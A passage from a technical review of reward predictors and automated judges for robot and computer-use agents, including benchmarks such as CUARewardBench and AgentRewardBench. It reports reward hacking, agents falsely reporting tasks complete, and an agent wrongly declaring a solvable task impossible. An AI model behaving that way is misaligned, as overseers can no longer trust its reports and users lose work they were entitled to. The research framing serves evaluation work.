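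These gains are modest, and they would probably be smaller on a new task because the examples come from the same tasks as the test. The experiment also has no version with an equal number of successful examples, which might have helped too. Stronger evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who found that adding failed runs to the training data improved a predictor's ranking of new recordings.

Tian and colleagues answer four objections to their position. One is that vision-language models have already been trained on plenty of accidents and failures from the internet. They reply that such material rarely shows robots and doesn't indicate which behaviours people would penalise. Their results support this, because GVL used GPT-5 and still overrated bad attempts.

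Another objection is that the models lack information, since a camera can't register force or touch. People judge the attempts accurately without those signals, but this answers the objection less well if the evaluators watched the robot in person. People who run the trials probably do, and they would have had a better view than the cameras and could have heard a collision.

To avoid collecting dangerous failures, some researchers would rather have a model report its uncertainty. Tian and colleagues answer that a model can't learn from successful examples alone how often it wrongly accepts a failure. They seem right about the average error rate, although a model could still flag unfamiliar situations, as Xu and Denil's guard does.

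The last objection is that robots should have rewards that a program can verify, such as a formal rule that the lid must never touch the bowl. Tian and colleagues accept that such rules are useful but doubt that anyone can write enough of them for an open world, and expect the two approaches to work together. A rule would be better for the lid if a sensor can detect the contact, but a rule for folding a napkin without tearing it is much harder to write.

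### When an agent trains against a predictor

Overrating a few bad attempts does limited harm if a person reads the scores. It does more harm when an agent searches for high scores, because the search favors actions that the predictor overrates. Suppose an agent proposes 16 equally good actions and the predictor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring action will be overrated by about 0.18 on average, even though the predictor's errors average zero across all actions.

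Training can push this much further, and researchers call the result reward hacking. In Choudhury's run where success fell from 82% to 70%, the predictor had learned from 10,000 attempts, and the decline began after 400 training steps. He attributes such declines either to the agent drifting away from the behaviour in the predictor's training data or to the predictor having too little data.

Keeping each new agent close to the previous one and retraining the predictor every round both limit the drift. To deal with scarce data, Choudhury mixed the predictor's target with a second signal:

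$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here $A^{\mu}$ is the advantage of the action according to a reference agent $\mu$ that solves 65% of the tasks. Without $A^{\mu}$, the learner's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it rose steadily to 82%. However, the reference values came from about 70,000 attempts, so the method moves the need for data to estimating those values.

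Changing the loss did not improve success rates, which were similar whether predictors were trained to rank actions or to match numbers. This may be because the ranking version had fewer usable examples, since it can only compare two actions in a state that the agent visited more than once.

The problem is also hard to detect. Choudhury's several predictors all missed it. This weakens the case for relying on uncertainty, at least when uncertainty is measured by disagreement between similar predictors, because predictors with the same gap in their data can agree on a wrong answer. Choudhury knew that success had fallen only because ALFWorld reports it.

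### Judging agents that use a computer

Desktop tasks often lack an automatic check, so developers use vision-language models to judge screenshots. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Youtu-Agent Team, tests these judges against human annotations of 272 runs and 346 single steps. The runs come from seven agents and cover ten categories of software, and just over half succeeded.

The annotators chose steps that are hard to judge. The good steps advance the task without being obvious, and the bad ones look reasonable but do harm. Some bad steps occur in successful runs and some good ones in failed runs, so a judge that labels every step by the run's outcome will get some wrong.

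The most precise single judge was GLM-4.5V, a model with 106 billion parameters. When it accepted a run as successful, it was right 82.9% of the time, and it judged 80.1% of all runs correctly. On individual steps, no judge exceeded 68% accuracy, while labelling every step good would have been 53% accurate.

One of the judges, SE-WSM, was a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to evaluate computer use. GPT-4o labelled its training data, 860 runs from 43 tasks in the Chrome browser. SE-WSM judged 54.8% of runs correctly, compared with 59.6% for the model it started from, and recognised only a fifth of the successes.

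The team blames the narrow training data. By a rough calculation from the published rates, both models judged 21 of the 30 Chrome runs correctly. On other software, the trained model was right 53% of the time and the original 58%. The training therefore reduced accuracy there, as the team suspects, but it did not improve accuracy even on Chrome. Poor labels from GPT-4o could be part of the reason.

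To make the verdicts more reliable, the team combined three judges and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed:

| | Whole runs | Single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as good, and really good | 89.8% | 81.7% |
| Rejected as bad, and really bad | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Cases with a verdict (calculated from the published rates) | 65% | 45% |

The judges disagree on a third of the runs and more than half of the steps. The team argues that unreliable rewards do more harm than missing ones, since an agent can always make more attempts. But the missing verdicts are probably for the difficult cases, which a developer would most want to include. The team has not yet used the method to train an agent.

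At least for computer use, when these judges were wrong, they mostly had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. An analysis of 53 wrong verdicts by GLM-4.5V traced only one to information the screenshots couldn't show, the size of a compressed image file. Faulty reasoning caused 19 errors, and misread screenshots caused 16. In one of the misread cases, the agent struck through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge didn't notice. The remaining 17 errors came from misunderstood actions and a lack of knowledge about the software.

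### Agents that report their own progress

Asking the agent how far it has got takes fewer resources than using a separate predictor. Many agent programs already use the model's own signal to decide whether to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested agents' progress reports on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench.

The agent had to end each message to the customer with one of four tags, indicating that it still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. A program replayed the conversation and read the true stage from the environment. The program could not distinguish the first two stages, so it accepted either tag for messages sent before the agent acted.

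Of eleven models tested on all the telecom tasks, four usually left the tag out. The table gives the share of correct tags for some of the others:

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 are accurate at the start and end of a task but almost always wrong in between. Most of the wrong tags from models with this weakness name a stage the agent has already passed. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, tracks unfinished work perfectly but often fails to report that the task is complete. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash show a pattern similar to GPT-6 Astra's.

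The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra exclude the effect of a formatting error. Both models put their tags inside a wrapper that the strict scoring rejects, and under that scoring GPT-6 Astra would get 0% at every stage. Some of the late errors may reflect an ambiguous tag, because an agent could reasonably hesitate to call the problem solved when the correct ending is to transfer the customer to a human.

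A second test used scripted conversations, in which the researchers could request a report at any point. The main failures were missing reports and agents taking the next action instead of reporting. Telling the model the true stage didn't generally fix this, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model misjudged its progress.

The reports also changed without any change in progress. When Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The agent may have meant that its own part was over, but a program that stops when the agent reports "completed" would leave the task unfinished. Wang and colleagues recommend checking such reports against the state of the environment wherever a program can read it.

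## What counts as a failure

Checking an agent's report against the environment helps only if the environment's own test of success is sound. The labels in RewardPrediction depend on such a test, and on a broader view of what failure is. Shen and colleagues never set that view out, but it follows from the way they built the examples:

| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A run fails if it lacks the expert's result | Experts supply all the positive examples |
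| Failure has no degrees | Every step of a random run gets the label 0 |
| Ruin equals inactivity | Clipping turns −100 into 0, the score for doing nothing |
| The environment's checker is right | Native rewards label the padded steps |
| Harm on the way does not matter | An expert run's label rises to 1 whatever happens before the end |

A program can apply all five premises without human judgment and produce the same labels every time. This let Shen and colleagues make about 350,000 training trajectories. Each premise is true of some tasks but not others.

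### Failure as the absence of the expert's result

In the potato task, this premise is true almost by definition, because the expert's result is a hot potato on the dining table and any agent that gets one there has succeeded.

A test can reject a successful run when several results would satisfy the instruction, or when it checks how the agent reached the result as well as the result itself. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an audit of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks in which scripts check the outcome. Two annotators looked for successes that the scripts had rejected among the runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One found 37 and the other 35, with 34 in common. One cause was that the agent had used shell commands where the script required the graphical interface. In another case, the agent added a column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

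Whether an unusual route is acceptable depends on what the user wanted. Someone who needs 200 files renamed probably doesn't care if the agent uses a shell command, but someone who wants to learn the menus does. If a dataset builder uses runs rejected for this reason as negative examples, a predictor will learn that shell commands are a sign of failure in general.

### Failure without degrees

If all failures get the same label, the builder doesn't have to make choices with no clear answer, such as whether to score a hot potato on the wrong table 0.67 or 0.33. A single label is often right from the user's point of view too, because the user asked for a finished task and didn't get one.

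One of Liang and colleagues' robot experiments shows why strictness about near misses can matter. The robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on, but it tended to drop the corn beside the pot. RoboReward, the earlier reward model, often gave these attempts the maximum score of 5, which moved the robot on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the robot still succeeded 20% of the time, and it often dropped the corn in other parts of the dish rack that held the pot. After training with Robometer, which rarely accepted the near misses, the robot succeeded 70% of the time.

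This is a reason not to call a near miss a success, but it doesn't justify a label of 0. Robometer has separate outputs for progress and success, and the robot moved to the next stage only when the success output was high enough, so the progress output could rise as the corn approached the pot without ending the stage.

Labelling every failure 0 also contradicts Shen and colleagues' own definition of progress as 1 minus the distance to the goal state. By that definition, a random run that ends with the corn beside the pot should score close to 1, but the labelling rule gives it the same 0 as a random run that ends far from the goal.

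Liang and colleagues put partly successful runs in a separate category between failures and successes when they test whether Robometer ranks attempts correctly, but count them as failures when they test it as an alarm. Each choice seems right for its purpose.

### Ruin and inactivity

If the label is meant to measure only useful output, it is fair to give the same score to an agent that does nothing and an agent that wrecks the task, since neither produces anything useful. However, raising a failure's negative score to 0 can make a risky action look better than stopping.

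Failed runs differ in the situation they leave behind. Nie and colleagues show two examples with simulated robots. One robot puts a bowl in a drawer but doesn't close the drawer fully, so another push would complete the task. The other puts a mug on a plate as instructed, but the mug then loses its support and stays tilted, so the robot loses the part of the goal it had achieved. The first robot left its task closer to completion than if it had done nothing, while the second left things in worse order.

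Liang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure, each with a typical pattern in Robometer's predictions:

| Kind | What the robot does | Predicted progress |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Drops the object or spills the contents | Rises, then falls sharply |
| Insufficient progress | Stalls, moves back and forth, or stops early | Levels off or wavers |
| Semantic | Grasps the wrong object, or puts a cup down instead of pouring | Stays low throughout |

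During a run, the failure detector computes the correlation between predicted progress and time over a short window, usually five frames, and raises an alarm when the correlation falls below −0.5. If a robot drops a cup and the five predictions are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the correlation is −0.85 and the alarm goes off. Taken literally, the rule would miss a run whose predictions level off at exactly 0.5, because they have no downward trend. To catch such runs, it presumably relies on small dips in the predictions.

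The failure-detection test used 100 real runs of seven tasks. Seventy were failures, split evenly between irreversible failures and insufficient progress. On average, Robometer caught 77% of the failures and correctly passed 70% of the successes, compared with 69% and 63% for RoboReward. Robometer did worst on towel folding, where it caught 54% of the failures and passed 56% of the successes. The figures for single tasks are rough because there were only 30 successes across all seven.

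Calling a failure "irreversible" goes beyond what the method can detect. A sharp fall in predicted progress shows that the robot lost progress, but not whether it could recover. The curve could look the same whether a dropped cup lands on the table, within reach, or behind the stove, where the robot may not be able to reach it. Nie and colleagues avoid this problem by noting whether the robot recovered before the recording ended, which is easier to observe but depends on the length of the recording.

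### The checker and the experts

A program that checks the outcome costs nothing to use and always gives the same verdict on the same run. When it accepts a run, that verdict is usually correct, and the audit of OSWorld-Verified found no false acceptances.

Rule-based checks wrongly reject runs much more often than they wrongly accept them. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares the checks used by five benchmarks with the verdicts of six experts on 1,302 runs by four web agents. When a check accepted a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the checks rejected 44.1% of the runs that the experts considered successful.

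One question was which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent's answer, a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, failed the check because it had to match "Acadia National Park" exactly.

The errors don't affect all agents equally. These are success rates on WebArena:

| Agent | Experts | Rule-based check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
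| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The check understates the success rate by 24 points for the strongest agent but by only 4 for the weakest, and it ranks Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts do the opposite. It rejected 69.2% of the runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and successful runs must account for at least 24.3 of those percentage points. Using the rejected runs as negative examples would therefore mislabel at least 35% of them. Discarding the runs that the check accepts works well for random policies, but it would not remove any of these mislabelled successes.

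The experts make mistakes too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert reviewed 30 high-quality runs that the annotators had marked as successful and disagreed with 8. In one, the task was to find the item whose picture is a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose a mattress listing with a phone screenshot. Even if the same share of all the experts' successes were wrong, and the rule-based checks had rejected every one of those, the checks would still have rejected 24% of the real successes. Lenient experts alone are therefore unlikely to explain the problem.

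Language models can be used instead of rules to judge runs, but they tend to accept too many, whereas rules accept too few. The best judge that Lù and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, recognised 83.1% of the successes, but 30% of the runs it accepted were failures. For every 100 real successes, it accepted 119 runs, while the rules accepted 67. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports a judge called WebJudge whose estimates of agents' success rates differed from the human figures by 5.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 for the rules. An accurate success rate is useful for comparing agents, but it doesn't guarantee the correct label on each run that a training set needs, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out.

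A dataset builder could combine the two kinds of checker by taking positive examples from runs that the rules accept and negative examples only from runs that both the rules and a language model reject.

### When nobody could have succeeded

A checker can also be right about the outcome and still blame the agent unfairly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes to sort recorded failures before anyone learns from them. Each gets one of four labels:

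- **Genuine failure.** The agent didn't do the task, and a person would reject the run too.
- **Evaluator false negative.** The agent did the task, but the checker rejected the run.
- **Broken task.** The task is impossible, the reference answer is out of date, or the environment blocks completion.
- **Unclear.** The record doesn't contain enough evidence to decide.

Only genuine failures go on to a diagnosis of what the agent did wrong. Sorting the records is difficult. Two language models labelled 150 records and disagreed on the verdict or the category for 74 of them. Two groups of people then independently reviewed those 74 and another 30 on which the models had agreed.

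Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel an order that has already left the warehouse, and the shop has no way to do so. The agent looks up the order, explains the situation and stops. No run could have been better, but no solver can demonstrate the cancellation, so the dataset has no positive example of this task. A checker that looks for a cancelled order records a failure. Sorting the run under "broken task" removes the blame but gives the agent no credit for finding out, and an agent that did nothing would get the same label. (In τ-bench, idle agents even pass such tasks.)

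Rewarding every refusal would be worse. One question in AgentRewardBench was how long it takes to drive from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. The agent had the answer on its screen but reported that the task was impossible, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, accepted the run. The label for a refusal therefore has to depend on whether the task was impossible and whether the agent had checked.

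### Harm on the way to the goal

The case for ignoring harm is that nobody has a general test for it. In ALFWorld, an agent can open every cabinet in the house without harming anyone. Builders who wanted to penalise harm would first have to decide what counts as harm, and they would probably disagree.

The hard example is a robot that knocks a lid into a bowl before putting the lid on the table. Three reward models scored this attempt highly. Shen and colleagues' definition of progress would also score it highly, because the definition depends only on the current state and the goal. If the lid ends up on the table and the bowl is still standing, the collision doesn't affect the final reward. Adding the bowl's position to the goal would detect a collision that moved the bowl, but not one that left it in place.

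In that example, avoiding the bowl was an explicit part of the instruction. Users leave most such conditions unstated. Lù and colleagues therefore asked their experts a separate question about whether a run had side effects, whether or not it succeeded. If a user wants one product and the agent buys it along with several irrelevant ones, the run has a side effect.

Automatic detection of side effects worked badly. When GPT-4o mini was asked the same question, only about 7% of its warnings were correct, and it caught between 32% and 76% of the real cases, depending on what it was shown of the page. GPT-4o mini is small and now old, so a newer model may do much better, but someone would first have to test it against human judgements.

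Robot data have a similar gap. Of the 25,592 successful runs that Nie and colleagues kept, 7,663 (30%) contained a stall or a setback, which a success label alone would hide. Even their event labels record lost progress but not harm, so a dropped sponge and a dropped glass get the same label. Liang and colleagues say that they did not train Robometer to predict safety-critical states, and they suggest adding a separate output for safety.

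### Which premises matter for which use

How much damage a false premise does depends on what the predictor is for:

| Premise | Ranking candidate actions | Training an agent | Certifying that a task was done safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the expert's result counts | Harmless if all candidates follow one route | Discourages other valid routes | Rejects some good runs |
| Failure has no degrees | Leaves unfinished states tied | Wastes the good steps of failed runs | Harmless |
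| Ruin equals inactivity | Harmless if no action is fatal | Encourages gambling | Hides damage |
| The checker is right | Harmless if it misjudges all candidates alike | Penalises real successes | Dangerous if it accepts bad runs |
| Harm does not matter | Harmless in a simulator | Can teach damaging shortcuts | Never harmless |

Ranking tolerates errors better than the other uses, since only the order matters and the agent can often correct a poor choice at the next step. But it needs graded scores. Nearly all candidate actions lead to unfinished states, so a predictor that scored all of these 0 would be useless. The rising labels on expert runs provide grades only along the expert's route.

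Training magnifies a checker's errors because the agent encounters them thousands of times. An agent can still learn from a checker that rejects 44% of successes, because most of the trajectories the checker accepts are real successes. The rejected successes do more harm if they are used as negative examples, because the agent then gets low scores for doing the task correctly.

Certification, by contrast, needs a strict line between success and failure, because a wrong acceptance can leave harm undiscovered, while a wrong rejection only leads to another attempt or a second look. The clean audit of OSWorld-Verified is only partly reassuring here. It tested whether the scripts identified success correctly, but a script that checks the final file can't detect what the agent did to other files along the way.

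### What a fuller label would record

Most of these problems come from squeezing several facts into one number. A fuller label would keep them apart:

| Field | What it records | Who could fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Success, failure, correct refusal or unresolved | Checker, with people reviewing a sample |
| Furthest progress | The highest point reached, and when | Program if the environment has subgoals, otherwise a person |
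| Reversibility | Whether anyone could still complete the task | Solver started from the last state, or a person |
| Harm | What the agent damaged or risked, and when | Mostly people |
| Reason for ending | Agent stopped, fatal action, time limit or breakdown | The program that runs the environment |

The labels for five hard cases might look like this. The near miss gets 0.67 under the convention that a label is the fraction of correct actions, here four out of six.

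| Run | Outcome | Furthest progress | Still possible? | Harm | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot potato on the wrong table | Failure | 0.67 | Yes | None | Agent stopped |
| Column added at D, where any position would do | Success | 1 | Done | None | Agent stopped |
| Block tower finished, then taken apart | Failure | 1 | Yes | None | Time limit |
| Lid on the table after hitting the bowl | Failure, because the instruction forbade contact | 1 for placing the lid | No, the collision has happened | Collision | Robot stopped |
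| Order that nobody can cancel | Correct refusal | Not applicable | No | None | Agent stopped |

Under the five premises, the lid would end with a label of 1, and the other four runs could all end with 0.

"Unresolved" should be a separate outcome value because some records don't show whether the run succeeded. Nie and colleagues kept 42 robot runs with uncertain final outcomes because the recordings still showed that one moment was better or worse than another. These are a tiny share of their 72,592 runs, but that share doesn't measure how often outcomes are unclear. The dataset includes only runs with a clear success or at least one usable comparison, so it leaves out uncertain runs that had no usable comparison. Their "failure" class also includes runs that were merely incomplete when the recording stopped. Noting why each run ended would separate these from the other failures.

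Some fields take much more work to fill in than others. Recording the reason a run ended takes almost none. In text environments, a program could often test reversibility by checking whether the solver can finish the task from the state the agent left behind. This is easy in BlocksWorld and harder where the solver follows a fixed script. As a first screen for harm, the program could also compare the environment before and after the run and list the changes that the task didn't require.

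Human time is the main expense. Nie and colleagues' event marking went at five runs a minute, and at that pace one annotator would need nearly 1,200 hours to mark 350,000 trajectories. Checking the labels takes more time. In their work, a language model and a person both labelled 8,146 runs, and 1,370 of these needed another reviewer. The reviewer sided with the person in 1,079 cases and with the model in 230, changed both labels in 47, and could not resolve 14. Relying on the model alone would have left errors in at least about 14% of the runs.

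Harm will probably be the least reliable field. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that an automatic verifier agreed with people less often about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded, and attributes this to the subjectivity of judging a process. RoboArena offers a practical model. Tian and colleagues describe how its evaluators give a score, say which of two attempts was better, and write down why, citing for example an unstable grasp or an unsafe contact. A written reason is harder to train on than a number, but people can reread it when the definition of harm changes.

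A builder with a small budget could log why each run ended and the furthest point it reached. Human reviewers could then look only for harm in the runs the checker accepts and for successes among those it rejects.
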